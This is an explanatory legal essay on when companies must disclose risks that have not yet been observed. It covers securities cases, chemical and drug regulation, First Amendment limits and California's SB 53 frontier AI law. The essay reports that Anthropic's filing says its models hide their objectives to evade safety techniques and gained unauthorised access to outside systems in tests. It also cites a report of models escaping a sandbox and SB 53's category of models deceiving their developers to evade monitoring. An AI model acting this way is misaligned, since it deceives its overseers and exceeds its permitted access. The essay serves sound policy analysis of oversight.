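| Risk | Item 105 | Item 303 | ASC 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a ruinous accident | Yes | Probably not, because it is unlikely | No, because nothing has happened yet |
| 40% chance of losing a $5 million dispute | No, because the sum is too small | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
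| 30% chance of losing a $2 billion lawsuit already in court | Yes | Probably | Yes, in the notes |
| A new law that will ban the main product in four years | Yes | Yes | No, because it threatens future sales |

Most concerns about catastrophic AI risk resemble the first row, so a developer would mainly disclose them as risk factors.

### The cold remedy that may have damaged people's sense of smell

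In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how strong the evidence of a side effect must be before investors would care about it. Investors alleged that Zicam Cold Remedy accounted for about 70 per cent of Matrixx's sales, and that the company had kept quiet about users who lost their sense of smell. The Court had to assume that these allegations were true, because it was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead.

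In 1999 a neurologist told Matrixx about a cluster of patients who had lost their sense of smell after using its cold remedy, Zicam. At least one of them had not had a cold. In 2002 a researcher at the University of Colorado pointed a Matrixx vice president to earlier studies linking a similar zinc compound to loss of smell. The vice president told her that the company had done no studies of its own but had hired a consultant to review the product. By September 2003 one of the researcher's colleagues had seen ten patients who had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam.

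Colds can damage the sense of smell, so a count of Zicam users who lost theirs is weak evidence that the product was the cause. The case of the patient without a cold was stronger evidence, as was that of a 55-year-old man whose nose burned severely when he used the product and who lost his sense of smell immediately afterwards. The FDA also gives weight to such timing when it judges single cases in drug trials.

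The Colorado doctor planned to present the cases at a conference. Matrixx told him he could not use its name or its products' names, and he removed Zicam from his poster. In October 2003 the company announced it had "very strong momentum" and expected revenue to rise by more than 50 per cent. In January it raised the forecast to 80 per cent.

At the end of that month, Dow Jones reported that the FDA was looking into complaints about the remedy, and the shares fell from $13.55 to $11.97. Matrixx replied that any claim that its products caused loss of smell was "completely unfounded and misleading" (Arnold & Porter, 2011). The share price recovered. According to Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality*, Matrixx later acknowledged that there was too little scientific evidence to confirm or refute a link.

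The Court unanimously rejected Matrixx's argument that reports of a side effect could not be material unless there were a statistically significant number of them, although this would have given companies a clear rule. Doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, and the Court reasoned that reasonable investors would sometimes do so too (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Supreme Court*). A significance test would also have been hard to apply to Zicam, because the ten patients came from a clinic and there was no comparison group.

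Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* points out that the investors did not have to show that Zicam caused the harm. Serious enough reports could lead to FDA action or expensive lawsuits even if the product was harmless. A 10 per cent chance of losing a product that brings in 70 per cent of sales is an expected loss of 7 per cent of sales.

The Court did not require companies to disclose every complaint, and it accepted that reasonable investors would often consider such reports unimportant. There must be "something more" than the existence of reports, and according to HBW Insight (2011), the Court said this could come from the reports' source, content and context. Companies therefore have to judge which reports matter, and a court may later review their decisions with hindsight. In 2009, after more than 130 reports of lost smell, the FDA warned people to stop using the nasal products,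 and Matrixx withdrew them.

### When companies can stay silent

The case against Matrixx depended on what it had told the market. Justice Sotomayor wrote for the Court that companies can limit what they have to disclose under the anti-fraud rules by limiting what they say. The investors would have had a much weaker claim if Matrixx had made no optimistic forecasts or denials.

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), applied this logic to information that a company may have had a duty to disclose. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil that typically contains about 3 per cent sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5 per cent sulphur limit for ships' fuel, effective in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because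 the market for the oil had declined, and Macquarie's shares fell 41 per cent.

Investors argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to warn them. The Court held unanimously that a breach of Item 303 alone was not enough for a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. That provision covers lies and half-truths (statements that mislead by leaving out an important qualification), but not pure omissions, in which the company says nothing on the subject.

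The SEC can still punish a company for omitting what its rules require. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can also sue over omissions from a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Investors therefore have the most protection against omissions when a company first sells its shares. The company must later update its risk factors in quarterly reports if they change materially, but if it doesn't, investors may have to rely on the SEC to act. This makes the rules weaker for AI, because a developer may release several new models in the year after it goes public.

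EU law requires more continuous disclosure. A company with listed securities must publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible, though it can sometimes delay. But the EU's Court of Justice has rejected the American balancing test for deciding when a future event is likely enough to count. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), a case about the resignation of the carmaker's chief executive, it held that there must be a "realistic prospect" of the event, however strongly the event would affect the share price. A company would therefore probably not have to disclose a 1 per cent chance of ruin, but it might have to disclose an alarming test result, because the result already exists.

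### Boilerplate and risks that have already happened

A company has little to lose by adding another risk factor and may lose a lawsuit if it leaves one out. Warnings also protect optimistic forecasts, because under a 1995 federal law investors generally cannot sue a public company over a forecast that came with meaningful cautionary statements. The law does not cover initial public offerings, but courts apply a similar doctrine to them. Companies therefore publish long lists that mix serious dangers with routine ones. The SEC tried to shorten these lists in 2020 by requiring companies to add a summary when the risk factor section exceeds 15 pages and to move generic risks to the end.

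A warning can also mislead if the company presents something that has already happened as a possibility. In November 2003, for example, Matrixx warned that product liability claims could seriously harm its business, but did not mention that two people had already sued it, alleging damage to their sense of smell.

Facebook's investors made a similar complaint about its annual report for 2016, which warned that improper use of its users' data by outsiders could damage its business. By then the company knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on many of its users. A federal appeals court in California allowed the investors' claim to go ahead in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on it. Some other courts have been more willing to treat risk factors as statements only about the future.

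A company can truthfully write that a harm "could" happen if no one has yet observed it, but the company may have evidence of the risk. If a developer has already found that its model can help someone make a weapon, a warning that future models might have this ability could be a half-truth.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

The AI developer Anthropic had to write risk factors because it wanted to sell shares to the public. A private developer with the same knowledge would have no such duty. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's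 IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

Some of the warnings describe specific things that have already happened. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. This wording avoids the problem in the Facebook case because it presents the ability as a fact and only the harm as a possibility. Mills also reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

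Anthropic also warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned with its intentions "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This warning about the quality of its own evidence is a little like the list of missing information in an EU drug company's risk management plan, although Item 105 does not require Anthropic to explain how it will fill the gap.

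Anthropic was vaguer about extinction. It wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and downplays the danger. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity. A company that left such an estimate out of its filing could argue that investors already knew about it, so repeating it would not alter the total mix of information.

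A test based on investors' decisions is also not well suited to extinction risk. Extinction would wipe out every investment, so the risk gives an investor little financial reason to sell one company's shares and buy another's. A smaller disaster that bankrupted only the developer would matter more to that choice.

### Harm to people who own no shares

These warnings tell investors about dangers to the public only as possible costs to the business. According to Ortutay, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving another company's AI could harm Anthropic's business by causing a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Nolan quotes a warning that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

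Bankruptcy limits how far harm to outsiders can affect the shareholders' calculation. Suppose the accident in the invented example would do $1 trillion of damage to other people, and its probability is 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Shareholders can lose no more than the $10 billion their shares are worth, so their average loss from the accident is $1 million, half their average loss from the contract dispute. Investors could therefore reasonably ignore an accident that the public could not, since the average harm to everyone else is $100 million.

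*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products could do to people other than its investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically to its shareholders on how it has served those people. Chakravorti thinks its reports so far describe effort more than results.

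The statement would include who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti would draw on a register of 103 AI risks compiled with the charity Oxfam, using investigations, court proceedings, media coverage and technical reports. His examples are harms that people have already suffered, such as a false accusation based on a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm. The statement's writers would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to include a harm that has no victims yet.

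Being candid about risks can also hurt a company in court. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Securities law has no equivalent of the FDA rule that lets drug companies report a suspected reaction without admitting that the drug caused it.

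## Who has to prove what

Investors who sue over a missing risk warning have to prove their case, so thin evidence favours the company. But thin evidence counts against a company applying to sell a new drug. Besides setting an evidence threshold, a law must therefore settle who has to produce the evidence and who loses if there isn't enough.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward evidence on a question. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the decision-maker stays unconvinced. The same party often bears both, but a legislature can assign them to different parties.

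### One untested spray under four rules

In an invented case, a company sells a spray that waterproofs shoes. The main ingredient resembles a chemical that scars the lungs of rats. Nobody has tested the spray itself, and no customer has complained. Experts put the chance that the spray damages users' lungs at 20 per cent.

A regulator wants the can to carry a warning. A rat study would cost $500,000. Clear damage would raise the experts' estimate of the chance of harm from 40 per cent to 90 per cent, and a clean result would lower it to 3 per cent. Slight inflammation in a few animals would leave it unchanged.

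| Rule | Nobody runs the study | The study is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must produce evidence and show that harm is more likely than not | No warning | No warning |
| The company must supply the study, but the regulator must show that harm is more likely than not | No sale | No warning |
| The company must supply the study and show with 95% confidence that the spray is safe | No sale | Warning |
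| The law presumes harm from the chemical resemblance, unless the company produces evidence that the spray is probably safe | Warning | No warning |

If the study's findings are clear, all four rules lead to the same result. They differ only when the evidence is missing or weak, as it usually is for harms not yet observed.

Moving the burden of persuasion changes little by itself. If the probability of harm is 40 per cent, the regulator cannot show that harm is more likely than not, but the company can show that safety is. Under that standard, the burden of persuasion decides the outcome only when harm and safety are equally likely. It matters much more when the law requires high confidence, such as the 95 per cent in the third rule. The burden of production matters most when nobody has looked for evidence of harm.

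### When the regulator must show the risk

*Comment on Using Competition-Based Regulation to Bridge the Toxics Data Gap* points out that, under TSCA's preamble, developing data on chemicals "should be the responsibility of those who manufacture" and process them. But for 40 years companies had to test only when EPA ordered it, and EPA needed some evidence of risk to order a test.

As a result, little was known about many chemicals. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Closing Data Gaps* cites a 1984 National Academy of Sciences study, which found a minimum set of data for only 22 per cent of chemicals produced in large volumes. In 1998 EPA reported that 43 per cent of such chemicals had no toxicity data and only 7 per cent had a full basic set. These figures suggest that 20 years of relying mostly on EPA to request data had not worked, though they don't prove that the situation got worse,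 because the two studies may have defined a minimum set differently.

### When the company must supply the evidence

In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid version of a common drug for throat infections. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The solvent, diethylene glycol, was deadly, and more than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI. No law had required a safety test, so the government's case against the company rested on the label, where the word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

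Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling it.

The FDA's demand for safety data kept thalidomide off the US market. An American company applied in 1960 to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. The company still lacked approval when doctors abroad linked the drug to babies born with malformed limbs. Kelsey had not known that thalidomide caused birth defects, and if she had been required to show a risk, it would very probably have gone on sale. The rules have been stricter since 1962, and companies must now wait for the FDA's approval and also show that the drug works.

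The EU uses a milder version for industrial chemicals. Its main chemicals law, REACH, dates from 2006 and works on the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. This is a status trigger, and the tests become more demanding as the tonnage rises:

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main health data added |
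|---|---|
| 1 | A lethal-dose test and a test for mutations in bacteria, with exceptions for some older substances |
| 10 | A 28-day animal study, a first screen for effects on reproduction, and a safety assessment covering exposure |
| 100 | A 90-day animal study and a study of effects on the unborn |
| 1,000 | Fuller studies of reproduction and, for some substances, cancer |

A company can skip a test if it justifies doing so, for instance with data on a closely related substance. Companies registering the same substance must share animal studies and split the cost. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that a firm has little reason to pay for research its competitors can use for free, and the sharing rule addresses this problem.

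Once its registration file is complete, the company may sell the substance without prior approval, and public authorities who want to restrict it must show that the risk is unacceptable. REACH thus resembles the second rule in the table, which puts the burden of production on the company and the burden of persuasion on the regulator. The exception is a list of especially dangerous substances, for which the company must also persuade the authorities to let it continue.

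Tonnage is easy to measure but a crude guide to danger. A company that makes 900 kilograms a year of an extremely toxic substance does not have to register it. The system also depends on someone checking the files, and the agency's checks have often found gaps.

### Why the company is usually the better party to ask

The company knows what is in the shoe spray, has samples, and can test it before anyone inhales it. It can also spread the cost of testing over its sales. A regulator would first have to discover that the spray exists, then get the recipe, then find money for a study of one product among thousands.

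The same reasoning lies behind California's frontier AI law. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law relies on developers, which have much of the expertise, to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and on government bodies to verify what developers say.

But if the company can get evidence cheaply, that is a reason for it to produce the evidence, not necessarily to interpret it. If the maker of the spray designs the study, it can choose a strain of rat or a dose that is unlikely to show damage. The regulator can limit this by specifying the method. Cost is a better objection. A $500,000 study is a minor expense for a spray with $50 million in sales but would force one with $200,000 in sales off the market, even if both are harmless. REACH's tonnage bands partly address this.

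### Proving a negative

Companies often object that nobody can prove a product harmless, and strictly speaking they are right. Suppose a company wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million. By the 3/n rule, it would have to test three million animals and find no extra cases. Wagner, in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), quotes a calculation that adds three million untreated animals for comparison, which would mean feeding six million rodents for up to two years.

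Wagner separates questions that no feasible experiment can answer from questions that are open only because nobody has paid for the experiment. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called the unanswerable kind "trans-scientific". An experiment can test whether a high dose of a chemical causes tumours in 50 rats, but whether the chemical causes one cancer in a million people is a trans-scientific question. Wagner complains that US courts treat both kinds alike and make the injured person answer both.

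A law can limit what the company must prove to what tests can show. US drug law does this by requiring "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether a drug is safe. A company whose tests give good results has met its burden, even though a rare side effect might still turn up later. Likewise, the maker of the shoe spray could satisfy a rule that required a 90-day study with no sign of harm, but not one that required proof that no user would ever be hurt.

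This answer depends on someone being able to write the list of tests. *Certified Safe* would borrow the method US regulators use for aircraft, in which the regulator sets each requirement and the manufacturer plans an experiment to meet it. The paper notes that writing a complete list for frontier AI and devising reliable experiments for each item would be hard. Aviation regulators learned much of their list from crashes. For a harm without precedent, a company could pass every test and still have missed the danger, so passing is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an aeroplane.

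### Presumptions the company can rebut

Under California's Proposition 65, once the state lists a chemical as a carcinogen, a business with at least ten employees must warn people before exposing them to it. The law presumes that a warning is required, but the business can avoid giving one by proving that the exposure poses no significant risk.

The state made that burden manageable by publishing exposure levels for many listed chemicals. For cancer, the level corresponds to no more than one extra case in 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. A business below that level does not have to warn, so it needs to measure exposure rather than prove the chemical harmless. Many businesses post a warning anyway because it costs less than measuring or defending a lawsuit, and a presumption works badly if accepting it is too cheap.

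The fairness of a presumption depends on the fact that triggers it. A close chemical resemblance to a known poison is some evidence of danger. The amount of compute used to train an AI model is much weaker evidence, although the EU's AI Act presumes that models above a certain threshold pose systemic risk.

### The incentive not to look

Suppose a warning would cost the maker of the spray $20 million in lost sales, and the $500,000 rat study has a one-in-ten chance of finding clear damage. If the regulator has to show the risk, running the study costs the company an average of $2.5 million, which is the $500,000 plus a 10 per cent chance of losing $20 million. The company gets nothing in return unless customers will pay more for a tested spray, so a sensible manager would not run the study.

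Under the presumption, the same study still costs $2.5 million on average, but skipping it costs $20 million. The company will want to test.

Liability for injuries strengthens manufacturers' incentive not to test their products. In US courts, someone who blames a product for a cancer that appeared decades later must first produce scientific evidence that the product can cause that cancer. Wagner argued in 1997 that a manufacturer that does no research can therefore usually avoid liability, since victims and government scientists are unlikely to do the research themselves. A manufacturer that does test may give lawyers the evidence they need, and even an exemplary testing programme offers it no reliable protection. Wagner concluded that choosing ignorance is "only rational" for such companies. Wagner also wrote that there was no toxicity research on more than 80 per cent of chemicals in commerce.

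The argument is weaker for harms that appear immediately and for very rare diseases that point to a single cause. Victims of these harms can often prove their case without the company's help, so ignorance protects the company less.

In a 1995 passage that Wagner quotes, Mary Lyndon, another legal scholar, wrote that when a harm surprises everybody, the reason may be the innovator's earlier choices more than any real difficulty in finding the harm. A harm may therefore go unobserved because the company preferred it that way, and the absence of reported harm is poor evidence of safety if nobody was keeping records.

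Companies can also benefit from doubt about other people's research. Wagner wrote in 2004 that when the stakes are high, companies will pay to discredit public studies that suggest they are causing harm. Discrediting a study is worthwhile mainly where the regulator bears the burden of persuasion. In the invented case, a critique that lowered the experts' estimate from 60 to 40 per cent would save the company from a warning under the first two rules, but not under the third.

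### Remedies for ignorance

Legislatures can make testing compulsory, as drug law does for every new drug and REACH does through a status trigger. This removes the choice not to look, but only for harms the required tests can detect. Lyndon (1989), in *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity*, argued more generally that legislators can design laws to encourage data production, and would get more and better data if they considered the economics of research.

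A "should have known" standard treats a company as if it knew what a careful company would have known. TSCA's prudent-person test is a weak form of this standard because it does not require anyone to run a new study. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, would go further, using liability to make corporations rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. A court applying the standard has to decide years later which tests a careful company would have run. This is fairly easy if the law or an industry standard listed the tests in advance, but harder if the harm was new, because hindsight will make almost any test look obvious.

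Legal protection can make reporting less risky for companies. Under an FDA rule, a safety report is not an admission, and EPA capped the penalties in its 1991 audit. Neither protects a company from lawsuits by people it has injured. A legislature could offer more, such as immunity from punitive damages for a company that ran approved tests and published the results. The protection would have to depend on the quality of the tests, because otherwise companies would run weak ones to qualify. It would also do little in a case like DuPont's, where the company already had its PFOA results and kept them to itself. Such cases call for penalties for concealment, which Wagner proposed in 2004 alongside standard data requirements and subsidies for government research.

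A less burdensome remedy is to make companies disclose that they have not checked for harm. Under an FDA rule from the 1970s, a cosmetic whose maker has not adequately substantiated its safety must carry the words "Warning—The safety of this product has not been determined." The rule requires no evidence of harm, and the company can remove the warning by substantiating the product's safety. Shoppers rarely see this warning, perhaps because companies judge for themselves what counts as adequate.

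### When the US government has to justify the duty

In the United States, a company can challenge a disclosure duty in court under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The government then has to justify the duty.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests judges use for laws that compel speech. Strict scrutiny is the default. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it seldom succeeds. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, and requires that the law directly advance a substantial government interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases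 to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. This test covers disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made that test harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to tell women that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court held that abortion was a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they were unlicensed. The Court put the burden of justifying that notice on the state, and said a disclosure must remedy a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical". The European court that upheld the ban on virginiamycin set nearly the same threshold.

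Berkeley, California, required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. In *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the rule stand under *Zauderer*, even though scientists disagreed about whether the radiation was dangerous. The notice reported what the guidelines said and did not assert that phones cause illness. A district court set the rule aside the following year because it conflicted with federal regulation.

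The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, so California listed it under Proposition 65, and sellers had to warn consumers. The EPA and several other regulators thought it unlikely to cause cancer. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked the warning. The court even rejected a version that presented both views, because readers might think the experts were evenly split.

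This is a problem for any duty to warn the public about an unobserved harm. Legislators lower the evidence threshold because they want warnings while the science is still unsettled, but the court called the glyphosate warning controversial because the science was unsettled. A warning that the shoe spray may scar lungs, based on a 20 per cent estimate, would be open to the same objection. A statement that nobody has tested the spray for lung damage would probably be safer, because it is true whether or not the spray scars lungs.

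The court is also wary of laws that make companies pass judgement. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with content such as hate speech and misinformation. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judges suggested the state could still require companies to disclose their existing policies.

### The climate ruling and the AI lawsuits

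On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied a similar distinction to risk. It let California require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority comparing these figures to "product warnings in capital markets". But the court blocked both a requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers and a separate law on the financial risks of climate change.

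According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the risk law failed because it required companies to make predictions about future legislation, lawsuits and reputation, and to give views on how climate change should affect business strategy. The court considered these subjective judgements on a politically contested topic. The ruling is preliminary, one of the three judges partly dissented, and WilmerHale expects further appeals. If the ruling stands, a state will find it easier to make a company publish a test result than a forecast of what the result might lead to.

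AI developers have begun to use these arguments. Elon Musk's xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a district judge refused to block the law, but applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* and warned that xAI might still win. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute has urged the court to use a relaxed standard. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing and might delay legislation.

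xAI also sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that developing a model is an "expressive act", as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports. The federal government joined that case against the state. Neither law is about catastrophic risk. By the end of November 2026, no company appeared to have brought a First Amendment challenge to the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

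### Telling an agency instead of the public

Most of these rulings concern messages to customers, investors or the public. A company that reports confidentially to an agency doesn't have to put a message on its products or persuade its customers. Companies have sent such reports to the EPA and the FDA for decades with little constitutional argument, so courts have rarely ruled on how much protection companies have against having to file them.

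Courts can still block a disclosure duty when the state keeps the reports confidential. California once required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children and give the assessments to the attorney general, in confidence, on request. The Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement in 2024 because it made companies give opinions on harmful content and act as censors. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made charities confidentially give California the names of their major donors, although it based that decision on freedom of association. A report on whether a chemical scars rats' lungs is very different from both kinds of disclosure, since it concerns the company's own product and requires no view on anyone's speech.

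An agency that receives such a report can also publish a warning in its own name. The First Amendment does not stop the government from stating its view of a disputed risk, and the company does not have to endorse that view. But the public then gets a warning only if the agency reads the report and chooses to publish one, whereas a product label would not depend on either.

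## What triggers disclosure under frontier AI laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires frontier AI developers to publish some information and report other information confidentially to the state. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of it. Most of SB 53's duties are triggered by a developer's size or a model's release, and hardly any by the developer finding evidence of danger.

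### California's duties, one by one

The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Status as a large developer triggers a duty to publish a framework describing how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model and protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must also follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

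When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. The report is due at release, whatever the assessments found. Giving a model to another company mainly for testing doesn't count as a release, so a developer can test a model with outside partners for months before it must publish a report.

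Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that requiring companies to report risk assessments without setting a minimum for those assessments gives companies a reason to assess less. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to describe in their framework how they assess internal use, and to follow that framework.

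| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | Trigger | Evidence of danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Large developers | Status: compute and revenue | None |
| Publish a basic report on a model | All frontier developers | Status, with release setting the date | None |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large developers | Status, with release setting the date | None |
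| Send the state summaries on internal use | Large developers | Status, with a regular schedule | None |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Event | Harm, or a certain kind of deception by a model |

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law places no general duty on a company to tell the Office of Emergency Services when it learns its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. An employee who works on such risks may tell the attorney general, and the law protects that employee from retaliation if they had "reasonable cause to believe" the danger was real. This standard is close to TSCA's "reasonably supports", but it permits individuals to disclose rather than requiring the company to.

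An AI developer that gets an alarming test result from an unreleased model can usually wait to disclose it until the next scheduled summary, or until release if it is not using the model internally. A chemical company with an equally alarming rat study must report it within 30 days. While it waits, the developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it may stay silent, much as companies may under the securities rule in *Macquarie*.

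The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

### "Foreseeable and material risk"

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

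The definition sets an exact threshold for the size of the harm but none for its probability. Suppose a developer's experts put the chance that a model will help someone kill 1,000 people at 1 in 500. If "material" means probability weighed against magnitude, as in *Basic v. Levinson*, the risk could well be material, because the expected toll is two deaths. If it means "reasonably likely", as in the SEC's Item 303, the risk isn't material. The statute doesn't specify which meaning applies or what standard of proof the experts' estimate must meet.

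The word "foreseeable" does little to narrow the definition of catastrophic risk, because lawyers generally use it for what a reasonable person would anticipate, and people have been warning about AI-assisted biological weapons for years. The words "single incident" exclude losses that only add up to the threshold across separate incidents. A model that carried out 1,000 separate thefts of $10 million each would cause $10 billion in losses without meeting the definition, unless a court treated the thefts as one incident.

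In practice, each large developer sets its own evidence threshold. Its framework must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk", but the law doesn't set them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) writes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. EPA, by contrast, tells chemical companies which lethal doses they must report.

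A large developer breaks the law if it breaks its own framework, so precise promises give the attorney general more to enforce than vague ones. In the first public dispute under SB 53, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own safety commitments, which OpenAI denied (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

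A developer can also loosen its framework. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. SB 53 allows such changes, but companies must now explain material ones publicly, which is some deterrent. According to Singer, Bateman and colleagues, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

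### What counts as a critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
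- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The first three categories require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it as an incident until someone was hurt. According to the Assembly committee, legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm as part of amendments meant to address opponents' concerns. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

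Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and its evidence threshold is higher than TSCA's. The model's behaviour must "demonstrate" a material increase in risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has grown, before the investigation that an incident report is supposed to start.

The report can be very short. It must give the date, a brief description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether the developer was using the model internally. The state keeps the report out of public records, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed.

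### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026, use the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and the same four kinds of incident. The main differences, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), are as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
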